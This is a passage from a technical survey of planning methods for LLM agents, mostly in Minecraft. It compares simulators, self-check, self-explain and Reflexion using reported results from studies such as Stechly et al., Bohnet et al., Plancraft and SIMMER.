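Six of the nine models did worse with the simulator, one did the same, and only the two GPT-5 models improved, by a point or two. Llama 4 Maverick used the simulator on almost every task, and its performance fell the most. GPT-5 gained most in the two grid games, where its success rate rose from 0.77 to 0.89 in FrozenLake and from 0.06 to 0.14 in Sokoban. Judging by the percentages, there were probably 64 runs of each game, so it won about eight more games of FrozenLake and five more of Sokoban, and either gain could be due to chance.

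The models also answered questions about images and could call a video generator as the simulator. GPT-5 never called it, and every model outside the Llama family called it on fewer than 10% of questions. Rarely calling it may have been sensible, since accuracy was nearly the same with and without it, and the generated images were sometimes faulty.

When the researchers instructed the models to simulate before every action, average success on all four tasks was lower than without a simulator, and the drop was larger than when simulation was optional. The researchers attribute this to how the agents used the results. Agents got stuck in loops or kept revising their plans without making progress, and the more often an agent called the simulator, the less likely it was to succeed. This correlation is weak evidence that calling the simulator caused the failures, because an agent stuck on a hard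 task has more reason to call it.

Part of the loss may also come from the limit on the agent's turns. In the algorithm printed in the paper, a simulated action uses up a turn, just like a real one. If the experiments worked this way, an agent that had to simulate first had far fewer turns left for real actions. JARVIS-1's self-check avoids this problem because it takes no game time.

Results were better when a fixed procedure decided when to simulate. In WebShop a purchase ends the task, so Li and colleagues had the agent simulate each purchase in their fine-tuned model and buy only if the model predicted success. All seven agents tested did better. With at most four checks, GPT-5 went from 51% to 54% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 61% to 65%. GPT-4 Turbo gained the most, from 18% to 33% with at most two checks, but its gain shrank with a higher limit.

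JARVIS-1 also checks by a fixed procedure, but it checks every plan at the start, whereas the WebShop agent checked only the one action it couldn't undo.

### What makes prediction easier

Results are easier to predict in Minecraft crafting than in most of these tests because the inventory is a short list of whole numbers, the game reports all of it, and a crafting step changes only a few entries. In ALFWorld, by contrast, the model may have to guess what is inside a closed drawer.

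The plan also contains much of the prediction, because each crafting line lists its materials and product. An ordinary program could do the remaining arithmetic without error, so the model mainly has to know the recipes and the tools they need.

Models predict results much better when they have written rules. In the tests of Chen and colleagues, the better models scored between 0.56 and 0.72 with the rules, and no model scored above 0.15 without them. Mei and colleagues gave their models a retrieved tutorial, and the share of plans that matched the reference rose from 50–65% to 85–95%. That test favors the method, because the reference procedures also came from tutorials and a model could match them by copying. But the tutorials also helped agents finish real tasks. On a benchmark of desktop software, an agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed 28% of tasks without simulation, 31% when it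 simulated from the model's own knowledge, and 39% when it simulated with tutorials. Tutorials also let the agent benefit from looking three steps ahead instead of only two. Zhu and colleagues help a Minecraft planner in the same way by retrieving recipes from the wiki.

The form of the prediction also affects its accuracy. In *Long-Horizon Textual World Modeling through Structured Reasoning*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2026, a different team from the one behind JARVIS-1) trained a model to list only what each action changes, for the whole sequence in a single call. A program then applies the changes and copies everything else forward, so the model can't lose or alter untouched items by miscopying them. At ten steps ahead, the model's score on SciWorld was 12% higher in relative terms than that of the strongest rival working from the raw history, and its error on a set of classic text adventures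 was nearly 30% lower.

Following a self-check format may not be enough for a planner to predict results accurately. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Internalizing the Future*, trained a small model to write a forecast before each action in search and mathematics tasks. When they added the forecasts only in the last stages of training, the model learned to write convincing forecasts that were often wrong, which they call the "format-capability gap". The single worked example in JARVIS-1's prompt carries a similar risk, because it shows a model how to lay out a simulation but covers only one recipe. A model that hasn't learned the recipe for a furnace could follow the layout and still get the recipe wrong.

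Finally, the agent can replace predictions with observations. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) lists this among several remedies for accumulating error, none of which removes it completely. In Chen and colleagues' tests, models that saw the true state after each action kept an almost steady score, from 0.43 at the start to 0.39 at the end, even without detailed rules. Minecraft reports the inventory after every step, so a planner can rerun its check from the real inventory partway through a plan. At 95% accuracy per step, its chance of predicting all 13 steps of a plan correctly is 0.51. If it reruns the check after six steps, its chance of predicting the remaining seven correctly is 0.70.

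## How reliably a language model judges its own plan

Predicting the inventory is only the first premise of self-check. The model must also notice a flaw in its plan and repair it.

Noticing can go wrong in two ways. A miss is a flawed plan that the check passes, and a false alarm is a sound plan that the check rejects. After a miss, the agent carries out the same flawed plan it would have carried out anyway, so the only loss is the price of the extra call. A false alarm can do more damage, because the planner then rewrites a plan that would have worked. (Papers on this subject use "false positive" for either error, depending on whether the author counts a sound plan or a fault as the positive case.)

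### How a check can lower the success rate

Suppose a planner writes 100 plans, of which 60 are sound. Two checks each catch 30 of the 40 flawed plans, but the first also rejects 6 sound plans and the second rejects 42. The planner rewrites each rejected plan once, and half of the rewrites are sound.

| | Careful check | Jumpy check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sound plans passed | 54 | 18 |
| Sound plans rejected (false alarms) | 6 | 42 |
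| Flawed plans rejected | 30 | 30 |
| Flawed plans passed (misses) | 10 | 10 |
| Rewrites | 36 | 72 |
| Rewrites that are sound | 18 | 36 |
| Sound plans at the end | 72 | 54 |

Both checks find the same number of flaws, but one raises the success rate from 60% to 72% and the other lowers it to 54%.

More generally, let *S* be the number of sound plans and *F* the number of flawed ones. The check rejects a share *d* of the flawed plans and a share *a* of the sound ones, and a rewrite is sound with probability *r*. The number of sound plans then changes by

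*r* · *d* · *F* − (1 − *r*) · *a* · *S*

The first term counts the flawed plans that the planner fixes, and the second counts the sound plans that it replaces with flawed ones. False alarms do more harm when the planner is good, because *S* is large and *F* is small. Suppose 95 of 100 plans are sound and half of all rewrites are sound. A check that catches every flaw but rejects one sound plan in ten then leaves about two fewer sound plans than no check at all.

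This slightly underrates good planners, whose rewrites should be good too. If a rewrite is as likely to be sound as a first draft, the formula reduces to 100 · *r* · (1 − *r*) · (*d* − *a*), and the check helps whenever it rejects flawed plans more often than sound ones, which is an easy condition to meet. A check does real harm only if it can't tell flawed plans from sound ones or if its feedback leads the planner to write something worse than its first draft.

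Missed flaws also do more harm when the loop repeats until the check approves a plan, because each round is another chance to approve a flawed one. If a check passes 10% of flawed plans and the planner keeps writing flawed ones, the chance that the check has approved one by the fifteenth round is about 80%.

### GPT-4 as its own critic

The best-known evidence against self-checking comes from *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models on Reasoning and Planning* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2024), which tested whether GPT-4, then one of the strongest models, could improve its answers by criticising them. The tests used 100 problems of each of four kinds. In Game of 24 the player combines four numbers with arithmetic to make 24. In graph colouring no two connected points may share a colour. Blocksworld is a puzzle about restacking blocks, and Mystery Blocksworld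 is the same puzzle with misleading names for everything in it.

GPT-4 wrote a solution, then judged it in response to a separate prompt. If it found a fault, it tried again with its criticism and all the earlier attempts in the new prompt, for up to 15 rounds. The researchers then replaced GPT-4 as judge with a sound verifier, a program that applies the rules and neither accepts wrong solutions nor rejects correct ones. For Blocksworld this was VAL, a standard program for validating plans. In a last variant, the program only accepted or rejected each solution, and after each rejection GPT-4 got the original question again with no feedback.

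| Problem | One attempt | GPT-4 judges | Program judges and names the first error | Program judges, no feedback, up to 15 attempts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Game of 24 | 5% | 3% | 38% | 28% |
| Graph colouring | 16% | 2% | 37% | 40% |
| Blocksworld | 40% | 55% | 87% | 68% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4% | 0% | 8% | 9% |

The paper's description of the second column as a "performance collapse" fits graph colouring, but the score fell by only two problems out of a hundred in Game of 24 and four in Mystery Blocksworld, which could be chance. Self-critique helped in Blocksworld, the only one of the four that is a planning task with meaningful names.

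The error rates explain most of this. GPT-4 accepted 5 of 118 correct colourings (4%) and 7% of the wrong ones, so its approval was no evidence that a colouring was correct. It also rejected 100 of 103 sound plans in Mystery Blocksworld. In ordinary Blocksworld it rejected 15% of the sound plans and passed 19% of the flawed ones, and these error rates are low enough for the formula above to predict a gain. It also judged Game of 24 answers fairly well, but it passed about 10% of the wrong ones. Since nearly all its answers were wrong, a loop of up to 15 rounds would usually end on a wrong answer.

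GPT-4's criticisms were often wrong in their details. It objected to connections that the graph didn't contain, and in the planning puzzles it was often wrong about whether a precondition held. In Game of 24 it sometimes calculated that an expression equalled 24 and then marked it wrong.

Stechly and colleagues conclude that the content of the feedback hardly matters, and that most of the gain comes from having many guesses and a reliable judge. Their Blocksworld results don't fit this well. GPT-4 solved 60% of the problems when the checking program reported only that the plan was wrong, and 87% when it named the first faulty action. Minecraft planning is closer to Blocksworld than to the other three problem types.

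The dispute is partly about an idea from computer science, that checking a solution is easier than finding one. Colouring a graph can take a very long search, but checking a colouring only requires looking at each connection once. Stechly and colleagues doubt that this holds for language models. If a model mostly retrieves answers that resemble its training text, the difficulty of the problem is irrelevant, and there is no reason to expect the model to be better at checking than at solving.

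### LLM-Modulo

In *Position*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) use their earlier findings to propose a way to build planners. They argue that language models can neither plan nor verify plans on their own, but are very good sources of ideas. They report that, on average, only about 12% of GPT-4's plans for standard planning puzzles could be carried out and reached the goal.

In the LLM-Modulo framework, the model proposes a plan and a set of external critics tests it, each for a different aspect. The model uses their feedback to propose another plan, and the loop repeats until a plan passes every critic. The model also translates plans into a format the critics can read and drafts the rules they apply, which people then correct. Any plan that passes obeys the rules as encoded in the critics, but the loop isn't guaranteed to produce one because the model may never propose a sound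 plan.

The cost is that somebody has to build the critics. As Kambhampati and colleagues concede about simulators, "someone has to write that simulator too!"

One argument against a language model's ability to judge its own plan is that the model takes the same time to produce each word whatever the question, so it can't be doing more work on harder questions. This is convincing for a model that immediately answers yes or no, but much weaker for one that writes out its check, because a plan twice as long then gets a check twice as long.

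### Checking every action in order

Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind later got a very different result with this kind of check in *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique*. They used models from October 2024, mainly Gemini 1.5 Pro. As in the earlier study, one model wrote the plan, judged it and tried again with its past failures as context, for up to ten rounds, but the checking prompt was much more demanding. It included the rules in PDDL, a formal language that lists the preconditions and effects of each action. For every action in turn, the model had to look up the preconditions, check that they held, and write down the resulting state. JARVIS-1 prompts its model to do almost exactly the same simulation.

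The table gives success rates for some of the puzzles. Logistics involves delivering packages by truck and plane, and in Mini-Grid a robot uses keys to get through rooms. For the last column, VAL checked the plans.

| Puzzle | First draft | Model judges | VAL judges |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Blocksworld, 3–5 blocks | 49.8% | 85.5% | 91.5% |
| Blocksworld, 3–7 blocks | 57.2% | 79.5% | 92.7% |
| Logistics | 60.7% | 93.2% | 95.0% |
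| Logistics, harder | 18.9% | 32.8% | 38.8% |
| Mini-Grid, harder | 39.7% | 43.5% | 52.3% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 22.3% | 35.2% | 37.3% |

The gap between the last two columns shows how many points the model lost by misjudging its own plans. This gap was small in most puzzles. The shortfall from 100% that remains with VAL as the judge comes from planning, since VAL correctly identified the wrong plans and the planner still couldn't write a right one in ten rounds. In the harder puzzles, this shortfall is far larger than the gap. For Mystery Blocksworld, better checking would have added about two points, and the other 63 depended on better planning.

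False alarms were very rare in this study, and most of the remaining errors were misses. Taking a majority vote over five separate checks raised the result on the smaller Blocksworld problems to 89.3%. On the larger ones, voting added about five points but used more than twice as many model calls.

The researchers also took the checking prompt apart on 1,000 Blocksworld problems, removing one more piece each time.

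| What the checking prompt contains | First draft | After ten rounds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rules, three-step procedure, order to verify each action | 55.7% | 79.5% |
| The same without the rules | 56.0% | 74.4% |
| Only the order to verify each action | 55.2% | 64.0% |
| Only a request to reason through the plan | 56.1% | 57.5% |

With the vaguest prompt, the check was nearly useless. The number of model calls also fell, from 6,100 to 3,400, where the minimum is 2,000 for one draft and one check per problem. The loop stops as soon as the model approves a plan, so the model was mostly approving plans with little scrutiny.

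One printed example shows how a model can notice a mistake in its plan and then make a new one while revising it. Block 5 sits on block 2, which sits on block 1, which sits on block 4, and block 3 is on the table. The goal is to have 3 on 2 and 2 on 5, with 1 still on 4, which takes six moves. The first draft puts 3 on 2 and later tries to pick up 2 from underneath. The critic rightly rejects it because block 2 is covered, but also wrongly marks block 2 as not being on the table. The second draft tries to pull 3 out from under 5. The third gets all the blocks into place, then tries to pick up block 1 from the table, although it is on block 4. The draft that finally passes unnecessarily lifts block 1 off block 4 and puts it straight back.

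### What separates the two results

The papers disagree less than their titles suggest. In ordinary Blocksworld, the clearest point of comparison, both found that self-critique helped. GPT-4's success rate rose from 40% to 55%, and Gemini 1.5 Pro's rose from about 50% to 85%.

Bohnet and colleagues also ran Gemini 1.5 Pro with the critique templates from the Arizona study and a single worked example of planning. On problems in ordinary English, critique raised the success rate only from 18.5% to 19.2% when the prompt didn't ask for reasoning. When the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, the rate rose from 20.3% to 29.7%. On problems in PDDL, it rose from 40.3% to 47.3% without that request and from 39.2% to 65.0% with it. Much of the gain therefore came from using PDDL and from making the model write out its reasoning.

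The size of the gain also depends on the model. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each gained just over 21 points on the smaller Blocksworld problems, while Gemma 2 27B, a smaller open model, gained nothing on Blocksworld and only a little on Logistics.

Giving the checker the rules raised its score by about five points in the table above. The gain would probably be larger in Minecraft, which has hundreds of recipes, whereas Blocksworld has only four actions, and these appear many times in any large model's training data. The JARVIS-1 prompt leaves the recipes out, so the second row of the table is its nearest match, but only if the model remembers the recipes well.

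### Newer models

The benchmark *SIMMER* gave six models the full rules of a simulated kitchen and asked each for a cooking plan, then had each model review its own plan against a checklist and correct it. In these March 2026 tests, the share of plans with at least one failure fell from 87% to 65% for GPT-5.4 and from 89% to 56% for Claude Opus 4.6. For the three open-weight models, it stayed between 98% and 100%.

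The models often repaired their plans badly. For Llama 3.3 70B, DeepSeek V3.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, the corrected plans contained more failures on average than the drafts. Gemini 3 Flash's average rose from 2.5 failures per plan to 3.0, even though slightly more of its corrected plans had no failures.

Models did better with another prompt, which instructed them to check the state, preconditions and consequences of each step before writing it down. With this prompt, 46% of GPT-5.4's plans and 48% of Claude Opus 4.6's had a failure. Both models also ran with more reasoning switched on, which may explain part of the improvement. But DeepSeek V3.2's failure rate fell from 99% to 74% with no such change in its settings, so the prompt probably helped.

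The most recent evidence is less encouraging. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues, 2026) compared six ways of prompting, including self-critique, on four language models and 50 planning tasks. The models received a plain-English description of every action and its requirements, and a formal model hidden from them determined whether each plan was valid. The best combination of model and prompt solved 78% of the solvable tasks. Some prompts seemed to help some models, but no gain remained statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. The more elaborate methods used 5 to 22 times as many tokens as simply asking for a plan.

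That study could easily have missed a moderate gain, though. Its 1,800 episodes amount to one attempt per task for each combination, and only 40 of the 50 tasks are solvable, so a gain of ten percentage points is just four more solved tasks.

Agents also acted step by step in episodes that ended at the first invalid action. Adding a critic did not improve on simply alternating between reasoning and acting. The best result was 40%, and most failed episodes ended with an action whose precondition didn't hold. The agents could have checked the current state before each action without risk, but mostly didn't.

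### A judge for household plans

Hariharan, Dongre and colleagues (2025) scored single actions in *Plan Verification for LLM-Based Embodied Task Completion Agents*, whereas all of the studies above scored whole plans. They took 100 recordings of people doing household tasks in a simulator, 1,408 actions in all, and marked by hand which actions were unnecessary or contradictory and where one was missing. A judge model then flagged suspected errors in each sequence.

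They report precision, the share of flags that were right, and recall, the share of real faults that the judge flagged. The miss rate is the share of real faults that the judge did not flag.

| Judge | Recall | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT o4-mini | 80% | 93% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 68% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 74% | 90% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 74% | 85% |
| Hand-written rules | 22% | 71% |

For every 100 faults, o4-mini caught 80 and wrongly flagged about six good actions. DeepSeek-R1 never flagged a good action but missed a third of the faults. The paper's headline figures of up to 90% recall and 100% precision come from different judges. When a planner model revised the sequence and the judge checked it again, o4-mini reached 90% recall in one pairing, but its precision fell to 80%. Gemini 2.5 did best overall, with 89% recall and 99% precision.

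These are good numbers, but a judge with high precision on single actions can still often reject sound plans, because one wrong flag is enough to reject a plan. If a judge wrongly flags 2% of good steps, independently of each other, it will reject a sound 13-step plan 23% of the time.

The judge would make some of the same mistakes in Minecraft. In one recording, the person picks up a plate and puts it on the table, then does the same with a second plate. The judge wrongly flagged the second pick-up as redundant. A plan for getting a diamond that makes sticks in two batches looks redundant in the same way.

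The study also leaves out the hardest part of self-checking. The judges read sequences that people had produced, so they had no particular reason to share any false belief behind a sequence. But a planner that checks its own recipe for an iron nugget is likely to rely on any false belief it had when it wrote the recipe.

### Giving up on tasks that have a solution

False alarms are easiest to see in Minecraft crafting, because one benchmark includes impossible tasks. *Plancraft* (Dagan, Keller and Lascarides, 2024) recreates the game's crafting screen, where models must craft items from a given inventory by moving each ingredient into place. The researchers removed a necessary material from 17% of the tasks. In some runs the model could end the attempt by declaring the task impossible, whereas a rejection in self-check only sends the plan back for revision.

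The next table covers runs in which the models could look up recipes. Success counts only the tasks that have a solution.

| Model | Success without the option to give up | Success with it | Average number of times it gave up |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22% | 12% | 0.85 |
| Qwen3 30B | 30% | 20% | 0.68 |
| GPT-4o mini | 23% | 20% | 0.60 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 52% | 48% | 0.51 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 67% | 65% | 0.08 |

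The last column seems to cover only the tasks that have a solution. If it covered all of them, Llama 70B would have given up too rarely to reach the F1 score of 0.71 that Dagan and colleagues report for its verdicts. On this reading, Llama 8B abandoned about 85% of the solvable tasks. It would have failed most of those anyway, so its success rate fell by only ten points, but that was nearly half of its original rate. It also used about a quarter as many tokens.

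The best model, Llama 70B, gave up 0.43 times per task without access to the recipes and 0.08 times with it. Without a recipe, a model can easily conclude that an ingredient is missing when it isn't.

The 2026 tests by Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues show the opposite tendency. Their models recognised an unsolvable task in under 10% of episodes and almost never gave up on a solvable one. Differences between the tasks may explain some of this. A Plancraft task is impossible because one ingredient is absent, which a model can find by going down the recipe, whereas in a puzzle with many possible sequences of actions the model has to rule out all of them. The models and prompts also differ, so these results don't establish that language models in general lean one way or the other. A developer using a self-check would have to measure both error rates for their own model and prompt.

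### Checks from outside the model

A plan validator such as VAL starts from the initial state, applies the actions in order, stops if an action's preconditions don't hold, and otherwise checks whether the final state meets the goal. Such a program is easy to write for crafting. Metagent-P, another Minecraft agent, has a rule-based verifier. Dagan and colleagues wrote a search program that finds complete crafting plans, and used it to confirm that the tasks they meant to be solvable could be solved. In an unfamiliar game, nobody has the rules in advance, so the agent has to build its own checker and test it against the game, as the ARC-AGI-3 agent does.

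A validator only enforces the rules that somebody has written down, so it can miss what *SIMMER* calls latent failures, in which every action goes through but the result is still wrong. For example, a cook slices raw chicken on a board, then cuts vegetables for a salad on the same board without washing it. Every action meets its preconditions and the game reports success, but the salad is unsafe. Some latent failures are also irreversible. A cook can add missing salt to a soup later, but can't remove the bacteria from the vegetables.

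Between 29% and 56% of the models' first drafts contained a latent failure. Feedback during execution didn't reduce these failures. When GPT-5.4 acted step by step and saw the state after each action, its immediate failures fell from 1.75 per plan to 0.06, but its latent failures rose from 1.11 to 1.98. The extra actions it took to recover from mistakes gave it more chances to contaminate something.

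In a further experiment on GPT-5.4, a prompt that only made the model track the state reduced immediate failures to 0.69 per plan but left latent failures at 1.13. A prompt that only made it look for hazards halved latent failures and barely changed immediate ones. A self-check that simulates the inventory is a form of state tracking, so it would not warn a Minecraft agent that it is about to use up its last wood before going underground unless a later step in the plan explicitly needs that wood.

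An outside checker can be used before the agent plays instead of during play, as in Kumar and Cohen (2026), *Localizing and Correcting Errors for LLM-Based Planners*. The task was to find a path between two rooms on a small grid. DeepSeek V3 often walked through walls that were plainly drawn in its prompt, and only 16% of its paths followed all the rules. Five rounds of self-critique raised this to 51%.

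The researchers then had the model attempt 60 practice problems while a program found the first invalid move in each attempt. For that position, the program added an example to the prompt listing the allowed moves. They ignored everything after the first invalid move, because the agent's position is meaningless once it has moved into a wall. With about 2,000 characters of these corrections in the prompt, 89% of new paths were valid, using a single call to the model and no checker. A similar collection of corrected recipes would suit a Minecraft planner, though the researchers didn't test that.

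*Towards a Belief-Based World Model for LLM Agents* (Kumar, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes how WALL-E and its successor WALL-E 2.0 use learned rules to check each action the model proposes before the agent takes it. If the action is valid in the current state, the agent carries it out. If not, the model gets the reason and chooses again. Because the check covers one action at a time from the agent's actual state, errors in predicting later states can't build up, but the check also can't detect a shortage six steps ahead.

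Kumar and colleagues tested this kind of check with three models in text-based household, science and navigation games. It helped Llama 3.1 8B in the household game ALFWorld, but made little difference to Claude Sonnet 4.6 in the navigation game, probably because that model rarely proposes an invalid action. In the science game they used the game as the judge, so the check made no errors, but one agent built on Qwen3-14B still did no better with it.

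In one example from ALFWorld, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to heat an egg and put it in the garbage can. The egg was already in the garbage can, but the agent looked in the fridge and on the countertops, then in cabinets, drawers and shelves, until it ran out of actions. The rules allowed this search because opening a drawer is a valid action. A second version of the agent could also ask which places might still hold the egg. After trying the fridge, the countertop and the microwave, it asked again and found the egg.

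## Self-explain: diagnosing a failed step from the game's feedback

A failed step provides information that self-check cannot, because self-check relies only on the planner's existing assumptions about the game. The step may have failed because the planner had a recipe wrong, there were no sheep nearby, or the controller got stuck behind a tree.

### Describe, explain, plan

The self-explain procedure comes from DEPS. When the controller fails to complete a sub-goal, the agent goes through four steps:

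1. A descriptor turns the state of the game into a short text that lists the steps that succeeded, the step that failed and what the agent now holds.
2. A language model acting as explainer reads the text and states why the step failed.
3. The planner receives the description and the explanation, along with everything already in its prompt, and writes a new plan.
4. The selector picks a sub-goal from the new plan, and the controller starts on it.

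Wang and colleagues write this as six equations, where *s* is the state of the game and *t* is the time step:

```
description   d(t) = DESCRIBE( s(t-1) )
explanation   e(t) = EXPLAIN( d(t) )
prompt        p(t) = p(t-1) + d(t) + e(t)
plan          P(t) = PLAN( p(t) )
sub-goal      g(t) ~ SELECT( P(t), s(t-1) )
action        a(t) ~ π( a | s(t-1), g(t) )
```

The plus signs join pieces of text, and "~" means the agent samples from a probability distribution. The equations simplify the agent a little. In them, it describes and explains at every time step, but the actual agent does this only after a failure. The equations also give the explainer only the description, while the printed prompt includes the failed line of the plan, with the materials and tool the planner had listed.

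In Minecraft the descriptor is ordinary code. The game supplies the inventory and biome as data, and the code puts the parts that matter for the plan into sentence templates. Wang and colleagues also considered using a human observer or CLIP, a model that matches images with text. A person would have to watch every run, and CLIP would need extra training on Minecraft.

In DEPS's Minecraft experiments, Codex wrote the plans and a different OpenAI model, text-davinci-03, wrote the explanations, so "self-explain" isn't quite the right name for what DEPS did. JARVIS-1 uses the same language model for plans and explanations.

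The DEPS prompt includes a worked example about a stone sword. The draft plan has the agent mine two cobblestone without a tool, and the step fails while the agent holds 10 planks and 4 sticks. The explanation is that cobblestone needs a wooden pickaxe. The second plan uses the planks and sticks instead of collecting wood again, and its first step is to craft the pickaxe. That step fails too, because there is no crafting table. Another explanation follows, and the third plan adds a table and works.

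The table was missing from the start, but the explainer didn't mention it until a step needed it. Each explanation covers only the fault that stopped the agent, so a plan with four faults can take four rounds to repair. Each round also makes the prompt longer. Codex reached its prompt length limit after seven or eight rounds, and the diamond run described earlier took seven.

### The explanation prompt in JARVIS-1

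Wang and colleagues carried the explanation prompt over from DEPS to JARVIS-1. It has a one-sentence instruction to explain the failure from the agent's inventory, followed by three worked examples, the failed line of the plan, and the current inventory. The model doesn't receive the rest of the plan, the agent's position, the biome, or how long the controller tried.

In all three examples the agent holds nothing:

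| Failed step | What the step requires | What the explanation lists as missing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mine 1 iron ore, no tool | stone pickaxe | stone pickaxe |
| Craft 1 stone pickaxe | 3 cobblestone, 2 sticks, crafting table | cobblestone and sticks |
| Craft 4 sticks | 2 planks | planks |

From top to bottom, the examples work backwards from the ore to the wood. Iron ore needs a stone pickaxe, the pickaxe needs cobblestone and sticks, and sticks need planks. The examples leave out that planks need logs and that cobblestone needs a wooden pickaxe. The explanation for the stone pickaxe also leaves out the crafting table, although the failed line lists it as the tool and the agent doesn't have one.

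Filling in these gaps gives the stone-pickaxe plan shown earlier, with a last step for the ore:

| Step | Inventory afterwards |
| --- | --- |
| Mine 3 logs | 3 logs |
| Craft 12 planks | 12 planks |
| Craft a crafting table | 8 planks, table |
| Craft 4 sticks | 6 planks, 4 sticks, table |
| Craft a wooden pickaxe | 3 planks, 2 sticks, table, wooden pickaxe |
| Mine 3 cobblestone with the wooden pickaxe | the same, plus 3 cobblestone |
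| Craft a stone pickaxe | 3 planks, table, both pickaxes |
| Mine 1 iron ore with the stone pickaxe | the same, plus 1 iron ore |

No single explanation in the prompt contains this whole chain, so the planner has to supply the rest from its own knowledge when it rewrites the plan. If it added only the items listed as missing each time, the agent could fail at the iron ore, the stone pickaxe, the cobblestone, the wooden pickaxe, the sticks and the planks before it reached a step it could carry out.

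Four of those six failures are crafting steps, which fail at once and take almost no game time. A failed mining step can take much longer. When the DEPS team measured its controller on single skills, it allowed 3,000 game steps, or two and a half minutes, to mine one iron ore. An agent with the same allowance and no pickaxe could use all of it underground before the step counted as a failure.

### How the agent knows that a step has failed

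Minecraft gives no signal when a player has failed to find iron. DEPS therefore uses a success detector, a program that checks the inventory for the item the sub-goal is meant to produce. The agent can conclude that the step has failed only if the item hasn't appeared within a time limit, which someone has to choose.

Sound steps fail when the time limit is too short. With the right pickaxe, the DEPS controller obtained one iron ore within 3,000 game steps in 40% of attempts, and three iron ore in 16%. It obtained one oak log within 600 game steps (30 seconds) in 39% of attempts. With a longer limit, fewer sound steps fail, but the agent spends more time on hopeless ones.

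Even an inventory count can mislead. In the DEPS diamond log, an agent with six cobblestone had to mine eight more. The log records a success but then lists eight cobblestone instead of fourteen, possibly because the detector compared the inventory total with the number in the plan. The stone pickaxe also disappears from two consecutive inventory reports and then reappears. The planner kept using the pickaxe anyway, and it worked. A planner that relied on the reports would have made a second pickaxe.

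An inventory check also can't verify a sub-goal that leaves no item behind, such as lighting a cave or building a wall. *Voyager*, a Minecraft agent published in May 2023 by a team from Nvidia, Caltech and elsewhere, uses a language model to check such tasks. GPT-4 writes a program for each task, and after the program runs, a second call to GPT-4 judges whether the task is complete, based on a description of the task and the agent's state, including its inventory, equipment, position and health. If the task is judged a failure, the same answer includes advice on what to do differently, so detection and diagnosis happen together. After four rounds without success, the agent moves on to another task.

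Voyager reports that these verdicts are sometimes wrong. In one case, the judge didn't accept string in the inventory as a sign that the agent had killed a spider, though spiders drop string. The planner then has to explain a failure that never happened. If the judge instead misses a real failure, the planner doesn't look for an explanation, and the agent carries on without something it needs.

Agents that operate a desktop computer also receive wrong reports of success. *Reflection with Action-Induced Visual Differences for Desktop GUI Agents* (2026) describes an agent that had to drag a table to the bottom of a slide. An ordinary model used as a judge marked most of the drags successful, but the task failed. The paper's improved judge detected one failed drag, but the agent still didn't undo it or make a better plan.

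In *Steve-Evolving* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a Minecraft planner attaches a time limit and a check to every sub-goal it writes. It picks the check from a fixed list of 13 types, such as "the inventory holds at least four oak logs". A program then applies the check, so the planner doesn't judge the result itself. This should prevent verdicts like the one about the spider, as long as the planner picks a suitable check.

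### Reflexion and the next attempt

Self-explain and Reflexion both have a model explain a failure. Self-explain uses the explanation to repair the plan during the same run, so the new plan must start from the agent's current situation, which might be the bottom of a hole it dug, with no wood left and less time remaining. In Reflexion, the agent writes a lesson after the attempt ends, then starts the task again from the beginning.

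Reflexion has three parts. The actor is a language model that attempts the task. The evaluator decides whether the attempt succeeded, using a rule, a set of tests or another model. The third part is a model that reads the attempt, the result and any earlier lessons, then writes a short text about what went wrong and what to do next time. The actor reads the most recent lessons, usually no more than three, at the start of its next attempt. The loop ends when an attempt passes or the agent reaches a set limit. The agent learns only through these written lessons, because the models' weights never change.

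Shinn and colleagues reported in 2023 that their agent completed 130 of 134 tasks in the household benchmark ALFWorld within 12 attempts, while the same agent without lessons stopped improving about halfway through those attempts. The evaluator for ALFWorld was a simple rule that stopped an attempt if the agent had repeated an action with the same result more than three times or had taken more than 30 actions. On HotPotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles, the lessons added about 20 percentage points. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, the agent scored 91%, compared with 80% for GPT-4 alone.

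Reflexion didn't help everywhere. In the simulated shop WebShop, the agent had not improved after four attempts, and the researchers stopped the test. They suggest that shopping requires trying very different searches, which the lessons did little to encourage. On MBPP, another set of programming problems, Reflexion scored 77% in Python, below the 80% that GPT-4 scored alone. For programming problems, the agent wrote its own tests to decide whether a program worked. Those tests passed wrong programs about 16% of the time on MBPP and about 1% on HumanEval. On MBPP the loop therefore often stopped at a wrong answer, just as a self-check does when it misses a flaw.

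Some of the gain may also come from simply trying again. *VRL-Bench* (2026) repeats Reflexion's experiments on ALFWorld and HotPotQA. In a HotPotQA experiment, an agent that saw no lessons improved from 36% on its first attempt to 50% by correctly answering 14 questions it had first got wrong. In the original experiment, retrying without lessons had corrected no wrong answers. The study also varied how often the agent saw its stored lessons, and found that showing them every time didn't always give the highest success rate. A lesson commits the agent to one explanation of the failure, and if that explanation is wrong, a fresh attempt is more likely to succeed.

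*DecompGym* (2026) measures how long reflection's advantage lasts. Its models write algorithms for large optimisation problems rather than play games, but the comparison is clean. Of the 119 cases where the first attempt failed, one retry with reflection solved 94, and one fresh attempt without reflection solved 67. After ten attempts, the two methods had solved 970 and 963 of all 972 cases, so reflection mostly reduced the number of attempts needed.

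Needing fewer attempts matters more in Minecraft than in a text task because each attempt to get a diamond takes between ten minutes and an hour. Each new attempt may also take place in a different world, where the lesson that cobblestone needs a wooden pickaxe still applies but a lesson about where to find iron doesn't.

An agent can also combine the two approaches. In *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026), an agent that gets stuck returns the environment to an earlier state and keeps its notes on the failure. A Minecraft agent would need saved copies of the world to do this.

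### When the explanation is wrong

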